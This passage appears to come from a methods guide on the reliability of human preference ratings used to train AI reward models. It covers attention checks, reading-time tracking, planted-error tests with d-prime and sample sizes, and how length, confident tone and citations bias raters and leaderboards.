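Attention checks catch people who click at random. Someone guessing between two responses passes one check half the time, but passes five in a row only about 3% of the time. Putting the problem late in the text, for example in a last paragraph that answers a different question, would also catch raters who read only the openings. It still wouldn't show whether raters had checked a fact that looks plausible, such as a date.

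Another approach is to show raters the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants return after three days to judge pairs they had already seen, with their first choices hidden. In 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response 68% of the time. This low consistency could come from careless reading or from responses that were nearly equal in quality. Labels of "slightly better" were less consistent, and the paper tested its models only on pairs that people had labeled "much better".

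Raters can also be consistent without reading. One who always picks the longer response will make the same choice whenever a pair is repeated. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that people often give answers without having a settled opinion, which can happen even when they read carefully. A project that treats all inconsistency as carelessness may therefore discard evidence that its question is unclear.

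### Recording what raters look at

At least two studies have recorded how people read while they compared AI responses. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text on the screen, so raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three raters judged each of 1,000 pairs of responses. Raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses, even though the prompt and both responses together averaged only 356 words and the researchers had excluded the longest tenth of the items.

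In about half of the tasks, raters went back to something they had already read, most often the response they ended up choosing. Raters who re-read responses tended to agree more with other raters. Those who took longer or moved back and forth more tended to agree less, which de Langis and colleagues think reflects uncertainty. A rater may therefore be slow because the pair is hard to judge, so managers should compare raters' times on the same pairs before judging how careful anyone is.

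The study's reading test was lenient. De Langis and colleagues counted a word as read if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds, and dropped tasks in which a rater covered less than 10% of the words. A rater had to cover only 36 words of an average task for it to be kept. A low threshold is reasonable because people's eyes pass over small words and one response may be obviously worse, but a rater who meets it may not have read most of the text.

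Chang and colleagues tracked people's eyes by webcam, along with their mouse movements. On average, people paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. With longer responses, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved through the text more slowly. Their reading varied a great deal, and some people barely read the response. Both studies suggest that raters, like the students who skimmed magazine articles, give the end of a text the least attention.

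Webcam tracking is hard to rely on for judging individual raters. Chang and colleagues set minimum levels for how much of the text people looked at, and 39 of 83 workers fell below them. The researchers then read the workers' written summaries of their conversations and removed 24 of the 39. A project that used only the eye data would have dropped the other 15 too, though some of them may have had poor cameras. Raters may also object to a camera, or read more carefully than usual because it is on.

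Projects with long responses may not need an eye tracker. In the same study, mouse position followed eye position only weakly on short responses but closely on medium and long ones, because people had to scroll. A record of scrolling could therefore give a manager much of the same information. For example, if a 500-word response has five equal paragraphs and a rater has them on screen for 25, 22, 14, 4 and 3 seconds, the overall speed is 441 words a minute, just under the threshold for a closer look. But the speeds for the last two paragraphs are 1,500 and 2,000 words a minute, so the rater can't have read them.

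Long viewing times are less informative than short ones, because a paragraph can stay on screen for a minute while the rater looks at something else. A short time on the rejected response is not a bad sign in itself, because people may stop reading once they have seen enough to reject it.

### Asking for written evidence

A manager can also ask raters to write something that requires reading. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) had raters write their own feedback on a short story before they saw and judged an AI system's comments on it, partly to encourage careful reading. The researchers did not test whether this worked. It seems better than asking for reasons afterwards, because raters can't paraphrase comments they haven't seen. But "no problems" is a legitimate answer, and a rater can write it without reading the story.

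A request about a specific part of a response is harder to dodge. Instead of asking why Response A is better, the form could ask raters to copy the claim they are least sure about from the last third of each response and say how they checked it. Raters who read only the opening would then have to go to the end. They might copy the first sentence they find there, but a reviewer can see whether it was a sensible choice. In the Suez response, if a rater copies the sentence about 1882 and links to a page on the British occupation, the reviewer has enough to find the mistake.

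This takes time, which the time budget has to include. It also doesn't catch raters who use a chatbot, since a chatbot can pick out a doubtful claim and write the explanation.

### What published studies leave out

People who use someone else's labels usually can't run these tests, and published papers give them little information about how the labels were made. The review by Mei and colleagues, which found guidelines in only about half of papers and data filtering in 6%, also found that 29% report raters' pay, 22% report some procedure for ensuring quality, such as training or a pilot study, and 46% report agreement between raters. These figures are generous, because Mei and colleagues counted any information on a point, however thin.

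Some studies may use attention checks without reporting them, so the true share that use them may be well above 6%, but readers can't tell which studies those are. When a paper doesn't report pay, readers can't work out how much a rater would lose by taking longer. Readers are most likely to find a figure for agreement between raters, but it can't show whether they read the text, since three raters who all skim the same opening may agree very well.

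Mei and colleagues looked for 37 pieces of information in each paper, but not the time raters spent. Authors could report this in a sentence or two by giving the average number of words per task and each rater's median time. Readers can question the fastest rater in the story comparison only because the researchers reported both figures.

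## Measuring missed errors by planting known mistakes

A manager can directly measure how many mistakes raters miss by putting a known mistake, or planted error, in some responses and counting how many the raters report. The share of these wrong responses that raters fail to report is the miss rate, which some papers call the false positive rate. Reading speeds and attention checks can show that a rater skipped text, but not how many mistakes the rater missed.

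### Building the test

The manager first needs responses that are entirely correct. Two people should check every claim separately and drop any response they can't agree on. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) used a similar process to build a benchmark of AI mistakes in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. One trained annotator labeled each response, another verified the label, and the researchers dropped the 3.8% of cases that depended on opinion or had other kinds of mistakes, such as bad grammar. Without this check, a project may penalise its best raters, because someone who spots a real error in a supposedly correct response will appear to have raised a false alarm.

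The manager then copies each response and changes one claim in the copy, such as changing 1875 to 1882 in the Suez response. One error per response is enough, because if a response has three and the rater reports one, it's hard to say whether the rater passed.

Planted errors should resemble the ones that models make. *Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) sorted the mistakes in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Among the wrong answers, 54% had a conceptual error, such as answering a different question from the one asked, 36% stated something false, 28% contained faulty code and 12% misused a term. Some answers had several kinds of error. Of the code errors, 48% were logic errors and only 2% were syntax errors. A test that plants missing brackets would therefore measure how well raters find a mistake the model rarely made. Newer models will have a different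 mix, so a manager should sample errors from the project's own responses.

Response length and error position need to vary separately. For the Suez response, the manager could add verified paragraphs to make versions of 500 and 1,000 words, with the same false date in each. The sentence with the date could go near the beginning, the middle or the end of each version. If the error were always in the last paragraph, a higher miss rate in long responses might only mean that raters pay little attention to endings. The added paragraphs must not give the error away, for example by mentioning what Britain did with its shares in 1880.

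Each rater should see only one version of a response, since someone who has found the false date will look for it again. Different raters can see different versions, so that every version gets the same number of judgements. The manager then mixes in unaltered responses of the same lengths, in random order. If raters normally compare pairs, the other response shouldn't mention the fact the manager altered, because seeing two different dates would alert raters to the error.

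A better way to measure missed errors is to ask raters whether the response contains a factual error and, if so, have them copy the sentence. A rater who answers "yes" but copies a correct sentence has missed the planted error. The preference label can't measure this, because a rater may notice an error and still be right to prefer the response.

Asking raters what mistakes they noticed prompts them to look for mistakes, so they will probably miss fewer in the test than in their usual work. To measure something closer to the usual rate, a manager can plant errors among ordinary tasks and wait until a rater has submitted a label before asking what mistakes they noticed. After a few such questions, raters will start to expect them. The manager also has to remove the planted responses from the data afterwards, or a reward model may learn from labels that favour them.

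### Why the miss rate is not enough

A rater who marks every response as wrong has a miss rate of zero, so the miss rate alone doesn't show whether a rater can tell correct responses from wrong ones. The manager also needs the false alarm rate, the share of correct responses that raters mark as wrong. This is why the test includes responses with no planted mistakes.

Suppose a rater judges 40 responses, half of them with a planted error. The rater catches 12 of the 20 errors and marks 2 of the 20 untouched responses as wrong, for a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%. A measure called d-prime combines the two:

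d′ = z(share of wrong responses caught) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For this rater, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5.

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes here that each response makes the rater suspicious to some degree. Wrong responses cause more suspicion on average, though some correct responses cause more than some wrong ones, and the rater marks a response as wrong when suspicion passes a personal threshold. D-prime is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong responses and for correct ones, in standard deviations. A rater who can't tell right from wrong scores 0, and one who catches 93% of errors but wrongly flags 7% of correct responses scores about 3.

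| Invented rater | Wrong responses caught | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 60% | 40% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Trusting | 20% | 80% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Guessing | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0 |

The balanced rater and the guesser have the same miss rate, although only the balanced rater has any skill. The suspicious and trusting raters have miss rates of 10% and 80%, but they are about equally good at telling wrong responses from correct ones. They differ in how sure they want to be before they report something. A manager could probably help the trusting rater just by asking for doubtful claims as well as certain errors. The guesser needs training, more time or different work.

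The formula has no finite value when a rate is 0% or 100%, so analysts often add a half to the count and one to the total, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21. The formula also works only with the plain yes-or-no answers. If the manager counts a "yes" as a hit only when the rater copies the right sentence, but counts every "yes" on an untouched response as a false alarm, guessers will score below zero.

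### A small test with short responses

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a planted-error test with 24 people who worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and technology, mostly in the US and UK. The participants earned $70 an hour, nearly three times as much as the raters for *PRIMEAPE*.

The participants saw 15 questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, which employers use to assess job applicants. One question asks whether a statement about free speech and democracy depends on a particular assumption about history. Each question came with an answer from GPT-5, which gave step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion. Participants judged whether the answer was correct and explained why. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning unchanged.

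The answers were 42 to 150 words long, with a median of 70, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. They published estimates of how often participants judged correct answers accurately and how often they judged wrong answers accurately, and d-prime can be calculated from these.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers marked wrong | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
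| Short | 25% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% | 21% | 0.3 |

With short answers, participants were slightly more likely to reject a correct answer than a wrong one, so they did no better than guessing. They did best with medium answers and lost most of that advantage with long ones. Friedman and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", with enough reasoning to engage people without overwhelming them.

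The evidence for this is weak. Seven wrong answers spread over three groups means two or three per group, so one unusually hard question could account for much of the difference. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, but it can't separate difficulty from length very well with so few questions. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of wrong answers caught were 13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long, and they all overlap. The groups also contained different questions, because the researchers sorted answers by the length GPT-5 produced. Writing the same answer at three lengths would have avoided this problem.

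The type of error matters too. Since the reasoning was intact, a careful reader could catch the error without looking anything up, by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow. Some participants did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end", but participants still accepted about half or more of the wrong answers in every length group. A false date in the middle of a paragraph should be harder to catch, because nothing else on the page contradicts it and many readers skim that part.

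Even the longest answer takes only about 38 seconds to read at 238 words a minute. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people miss errors in short texts than that longer texts make them miss more. Participants also knew they had to judge whether each answer was correct, whereas someone choosing between two responses may not be looking for errors.

### Errors that ChatGPT made by itself

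Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make. Kabir and colleagues studied real errors by giving ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They labeled its responses sentence by sentence and found errors in 52% of the answers. The labeling took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer, including time spent working out the labeling categories.

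Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then judged some of these answers. For each question they saw ChatGPT's answer and one by a human, in random order, and rated how correct each was. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers. They could search the web and run code, but couldn't open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

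In the later version of the paper, participants overlooked 39.34% of the wrong answers and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 34.82% of cases. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. An earlier version gives 39.34% as the share of cases in which participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, so a "39%" quoted from this study could refer to either measure.

The miss rate is quite uncertain. If participants reached the eight questions about equally often, they judged a wrong ChatGPT answer around 35 times, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider, because the judgements came from only 12 people and five wrong answers. Kabir and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether the programmers were good at spotting errors or just suspicious of ChatGPT.

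Still, these raters had the advantage that they could run code to test an answer, and all 12 did so for at least one answer. But they often missed mistakes when checking meant running code or reading through long documentation. Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors. With so few participants, they could easily have missed one.

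### What careful readers can catch

A manager who measures a miss rate of 40% can get some idea of how low it could go from the benchmark by Kamoi and colleagues. It contains 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on three tasks: writing a maths problem to a set of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question has an answer. After practising, fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the responses, or about six minutes per response.

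The researchers then tested experts on 35 cases from each of six sets (three tasks for each of the two models). The experts' average F1 score was 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of wrong responses a person catches with the share of their error reports that are right, and it is low if either share is low.

F1 can overstate how well people detect errors when errors are common. About 80% of the Llama 2 responses contained an error, so a person who marked every response wrong would score about 89. The separate figures are more useful. On the three GPT-4 sets, experts caught 82%, 95% and 86% of the wrong responses. The published percentages are consistent with experts catching 58 of 66 wrong responses in total and marking 2 of 39 correct ones wrong, which gives a d-prime of about 2.8.

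This is far better than the 1.0 that participants reached with medium-length answers in Friedman and colleagues' experiment. Some of the gap must come from the tasks, which Kamoi and colleagues chose because people could check the answers objectively with high-school maths and Wikipedia-level knowledge. The experts had also learned the same rules as the people who wrote the answer key. But training and time probably explain part of the gap, and even these readers missed about one in eight of GPT-4's wrong responses.

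Six minutes is a lot for responses that averaged roughly 90 words, with prompts of about 90 to 390 words. If time grew in proportion to response length, a 1,000-word response would take over an hour, close to the 55 minutes budgeted earlier for checking all 50 claims. The comparison is rough because raters spent part of the six minutes reading the prompts.

A manager can't determine the miss rate for 500-word responses from these three studies. The ChatGPT answers to programming questions averaged about 200 words, and the texts in the other two studies were shorter. None of the studies tested the same error at different positions in short and long versions of a response.

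### Why people miss rare errors

The miss rate also depends on how often errors appear. The evidence for this comes mainly from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people become much less accurate when the target is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives their miss rates as 7% when the target was present in half of the trials and 30% when it was present in 1% of them.

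Part of the explanation, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything inspect less of the image before deciding that nothing is there. The paper also cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers radiologists missed were in places they hadn't looked. In the other cases the radiologist presumably looked at the right place and didn't recognise the cancer, much as the second Suez rater read the false date and thought it sounded fine.

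People also become more reluctant to report targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes a general finding that people then catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. A manager who looks only at the miss rate could mistake this reluctance for a loss of ability, but d-prime would change much less.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to reduce misses of rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses fell readily when people could correct an answer they had just given, which suggests that some misses are hasty key presses. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that in later studies, corrections made only a marginal difference when the search was difficult. Hasty key presses are also unlikely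 to explain the errors missed by a rater who has spent ten minutes on a pair of responses.

It isn't clear how well these findings carry over to text. Fewer than 1% of cancer screenings and airport bags contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), whereas half of ChatGPT's programming answers contained an error in 2023. A rater who expects an error in every second response has a reason to keep looking. But raters also check individual claims. If a 500-word response has 25 claims and half of the responses contain one false claim, only 2% of the claims are false. A rater who checks them sentence by sentence will find almost all of them correct, and may stop looking for the same reason as a baggage screener. No experiment described above tests whether the error rate per response or per claim matters to raters.

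A better model makes fewer errors, and their rarity may make them harder for raters to catch, even if they are no subtler.

### How many errors to plant

If a manager plants errors in half of the responses, raters will soon expect them and will probably look harder than usual, so the measured miss rate will be too low. The safest choice is to plant errors about as often as they occur in the project's real responses. The manager can estimate that rate by having careful readers check a sample.

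*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) showed that planting targets can change how people search. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, with a T present in 10% of trials. One condition added 50 trials with feedback, either as a block in which half the trials had a T or as trials with a T scattered through the session. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the added trials helped because they made targets seem more common, and that feedback alone was not the reason.

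The improvement was mostly limited to the kind of target the researchers planted often. If the manager of a rating project plants mainly false dates, raters could end up checking every date and nothing else. The miss rate for dates would look excellent, and the miss rate for other errors would be unknown. Planting several types of error in roughly their natural proportions avoids this.

A rare type of mistake may need its own estimate of how often raters miss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that people playing a game caught 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A good average catch rate could hide a similar problem with, say, wrong drug doses.

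Some managers might want to plant errors permanently to keep raters alert. Airports already do this with a system that adds fake threats to X-ray images and tells screeners when they catch one. The evidence that it improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concluded that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each scan. Becker and colleagues note that making people wait before answering hasn't solved the problem either, which is a reason to doubt that a minimum time per task will do much to help raters catch rare errors.

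### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose a manager wants to know whether the miss rate rises from 40% on short responses to 55% on long ones. The usual formula for comparing two shares gives the number of judgements needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.55, n is about 170 judgements per group. Smaller differences need many more, with about 385 per group to tell 40% from 50%, compared with about 95 to tell 40% from 60%.

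These have to be independent judgements of responses that contain an error. Ten judgements by one rater give less information than ten by different raters, because a careless rater tends to miss all ten errors. If each rater makes ten judgements and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 320 per group.

Several judgements of one response also provide less information than the same number spread over different responses. The 24 participants in the critical-thinking experiment made 168 judgements of wrong answers, or about 56 per length group, but these covered only two or three answers per group. A manager with money for 170 judgements per group would do better with 85 wrong responses and two raters for each than with 17 responses and ten raters for each.

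The cost of a separate test depends heavily on the share of responses with planted errors. At $6.25 per 15-minute judgement, a test with errors planted in half of the responses needs 340 judgements per group, which cost $2,125. If only one response in ten has a planted error, the test needs 1,700 judgements per group, which cost $10,625. Mixing the planted errors into ordinary work is much cheaper, because the project is already paying for the other judgements. But the manager can't measure the false alarm rate from the ordinary responses, since nobody has verified them, and so still has to add some responses that are known to be correct.

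Testing three lengths and three positions takes 510 judgements in total, or about 57 for each of the nine combinations. Comparisons between lengths can pool the positions, and comparisons between positions can pool the lengths, so each length and each position still gets 170 judgements. Finding out whether position matters more in long responses than in short ones would take several times as many judgements in total.

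## When structure, detail and a confident tone replace checking

A planted-error test measures how many mistakes raters miss, but it doesn't show what they relied on when they accepted a wrong response. Raters who haven't checked a claim still have to say whether the response is truthful, and they can judge by surface signs, which are visible features that suggest quality without proving it, such as headings, a tidy list, lots of detail and a confident tone.

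Looking up the date of the Suez share sale takes extra time and can lower a rater's pay, but raters notice as they read that the response sounds like an encyclopedia. Even a skimmer gets most of that tone from the first paragraph. A rater with no time left for checking can therefore still form an opinion about accuracy from surface signs such as tone.

People judge each other's writing by its structure, detail and tone, often sensibly. Someone who knew nothing about a canal would struggle to write a fluent paragraph about it full of names and dates. A language model can write such a paragraph about almost anything, in whatever tone the user asks for, so its style is probably a weaker guide to its accuracy.

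### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Hosking and colleagues tested whether raters' overall scores reflect the errors in a response. Their 900 texts, mostly from four language models, summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of raters checked each text for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting like a person, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring the requested format, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting the prompt and self-contradiction. Another group scored overall quality from 1 to 5.

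The researchers then estimated how much each type of reported error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. The raters who gave overall scores weren't told to check facts and may have missed the factual errors. They may also have noticed the errors and not minded them much. The estimate can't separate these explanations.

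Raters also had trouble judging facts separately from other qualities. In attention checks that paired a response with the wrong request, raters correctly called the response irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in it. The mismatch didn't change whether its statements were true, and the instructions had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall impression that affects their answers to specific questions. If so, raters may not judge truthfulness independently even when a separate question asks about it.

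### Changing the tone with hidden instructions

In a second experiment, the researchers gave models instructions, unseen by the raters, that changed how they wrote. One told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth for technical language, as if from an expert. Including a fifth set written without any such instruction, there were 1,500 responses.

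Different groups scored quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each response was. The researchers carefully labeled 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives results for factual errors and excludes responses that refused the request. The bracketed counts are the whole numbers that match the published percentages.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors reported by raters | Factual errors found by the researchers |
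|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% (12 of 59) |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
| Assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% (14 of 57) |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% (15 of 60) |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% (11 of 59) |

In every row, raters reported fewer errors than the researchers found. The gap was widest for assertive responses, where the researchers found about 11 errors for every one that raters reported, compared with fewer than two in cautious responses. The researchers' figures rest on small counts, so assertive responses may not have contained more errors than cautious ones. But equal error rates would not explain why raters reported three times as many errors in the cautious responses.

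The instructions asked these raters to check facts, but they were paid 60 pence a pair and their median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That left little time for searching after reading two responses and answering a list of questions about each. Raters who didn't check would have had to judge factuality by something else, and the results suggest that tone was part of it.

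Responses that raters found more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, and the correlation for complexity was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, because a good response may come across as assertive. The rating form makes this more likely. It used the label "Persuasiveness" and had raters judge how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a rater who thinks a response is good will naturally call it persuasive. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause, since the researchers controlled those.

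The experiment has other limits. The researchers acted as the experts although they had a hypothesis about the outcome, and they acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. They don't report whether they knew which instruction had produced each response. They also used the majority answer from about four raters per response, so an error that only one of four raters found was left out of the total. Individual raters probably caught more errors than the table suggests.

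The instructions also changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and its responses tended to be shorter, with fewer factual statements that could be wrong. The researchers removed the refusals, but raters were still comparing texts with different content.

According to the appendix on response length, raters preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. They reported more factual errors in both the shortest and the longest responses. Long responses make more claims, so more errors in them would be unsurprising. The increase in short responses is harder to explain, but perhaps raters thought these responses were poor and so were readier to believe they were wrong.

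### Long wrong answers against short correct ones

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) had raters compare answers that differed in length and correctness. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each kind at about 100 words and at about 50. On Amazon's crowdwork site, 377 people in the US compared pairs of answers. Another 20 people, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, compared a sample of 200 pairs.

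Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, with ties counting as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

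By these ratings, the long answer with major errors would score 58% against the short correct one among crowdworkers, but only 31% among the experts.

The effort of checking facts can't explain the crowdworkers' ratings. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a mix of flute-playing and yoga. Anyone who read it would have noticed. The crowdworkers had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting, but reading two 100-word answers takes about 50 seconds. Their ratings for all 12 versions fell between 921 and 1091, and their agreement with the experts was barely above chance. They seem to have read little and tended to prefer the longer answer, so the result is better evidence about skimming than about raters who read everything but are unsure of a fact.

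Length also affected the experts' ratings. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, experts rated the long correct answers at 1180 and the short correct answers at 1040. Crowdworkers rated them at 1056 and 963. The short answers contained no errors, so neither group had good reason to rate them less accurate, unless they took "accurate" to mean "complete".

### Explanations that raise confidence

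In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied the same habit with questions that have a known answer. Participants saw a multiple-choice or trivia question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the experiment that varied the wording, 179 people each judged 40 questions. The explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The shortest were about nine words long and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

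People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Guessing would give 0.5.

The trivia participants had instructions not to look anything up, and most people in the multiple-choice groups lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had little except the text to go on. The experiment is therefore a good measure of what people infer from an explanation, but it doesn't show much about how raters behave when they have time to search. The models also wrote each explanation after choosing the answer, so we can learn little from it about the reasoning that some models show before they answer. Raters might learn more from that reasoning if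 it contains a visible mistake, but many participants in the critical-thinking test accepted conclusions that contradicted the reasoning above them.

Showing people evidence can also make them overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with help from retrieved passages or AI explanations. People had low confidence without help, while those with help were highly confident when they were right, but their confidence also averaged above 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale when they were wrong. Retrieved passages raised confidence more than explanations alone did.

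### How leaderboards adjust for style

The largest collections of preference labels come from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site described a way to separate the effect of style from the rest. The usual leaderboard calculation has the same form as the reward model's formula, with one score per model. Style control adds terms for style:

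P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …)))

Each d is the difference between the two responses in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each g is the weight that best fits the votes. The length difference is calculated as (A − B) ÷ (A + B), where A and B are the two lengths, and then rescaled. A 20-word gap therefore counts for much less between responses of 500 and 520 words than between responses of 20 and 40.

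Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the differences were rescaled to standard deviations, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival would win about 56% of the time. When length was left out of the analysis, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so voters who seemed to like lists may mostly have liked the longer responses that contained them.

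The adjustment changed some rankings a good deal. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leading model stayed first.

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the factors analyzed. Length still had the largest effect, with a weight of 0.238, and emojis had almost none. Responses with a very positive tone beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but the weight for that tone was only 0.029 after controlling for length, formatting and which model wrote the response. Most of the advantage may therefore reflect which models tend to be cheerful. The analysis measured friendliness, not how sure a response sounded of its facts.

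Both analyses are observational, as LMSYS and LMArena acknowledge. A response may be both longer and better because it explains its reasoning, and a leaderboard that adjusts for length would then penalise the model for a real strength. The adjustments also leave out some differences between models. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked through votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It noted that GPT-4o-mini tended to use lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused too often, which is a reason to vote against it other than style.

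A rating project can run the same calculation on its own labels with almost no extra work. A large weight for length is a reason to investigate, but it can't show whether raters are skimming or longer responses are better.

### Citations

Raters may trust citations more than headings because citations look more like evidence. But a citation is useful as evidence only if someone opens the source and finds that it supports the claim.

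In *Search Arena* (2025), users who voted on responses from models that search the web tended to prefer those with more citations. Citations that were irrelevant to the claim helped almost as much as citations that supported it, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant citations linked to loosely related pages, and a user who saw only the link would have had trouble telling them from supporting ones.

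Researchers seem to be more discerning. When they compared answers to scientific questions in *SciArena* (2025), they preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached to a claim. The weight for length was also lower, at 0.141 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena. Expertise probably explains some of this, since a researcher may recognise a cited paper and know what it found. But the two sites also differ in their questions, models and users' reasons for visiting.

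Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons by 102 researchers. The researchers preferred responses that drew on a wider range of sources, but preferred fewer citations in total. An increase of one standard deviation in total citations lowered a response's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by people with or studying for PhDs, raters also penalised responses whose citations didn't match their reference lists. Raters can spot that kind of mismatch without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that they checked the claims.

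The same analysis found no significant preference for longer responses, although the original SciArena analysis had found one. Hou and colleagues also controlled for how much content each response had that its rival lacked, and raters preferred responses with more of this unique content. Raters may therefore favor length mainly because longer responses usually contain more content, though the two analyses also differed in other ways.

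Even among ordinary users, the number of citations may matter only up to a point. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that length and the number of citations both predicted users' votes overall. In conversations where both models cited news, length still had a significant effect but the number of citations did not. Users may care whether a response has sources but not how many it has, though the smaller set of conversations would also have made an effect harder to detect.

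### When surface signs are useful

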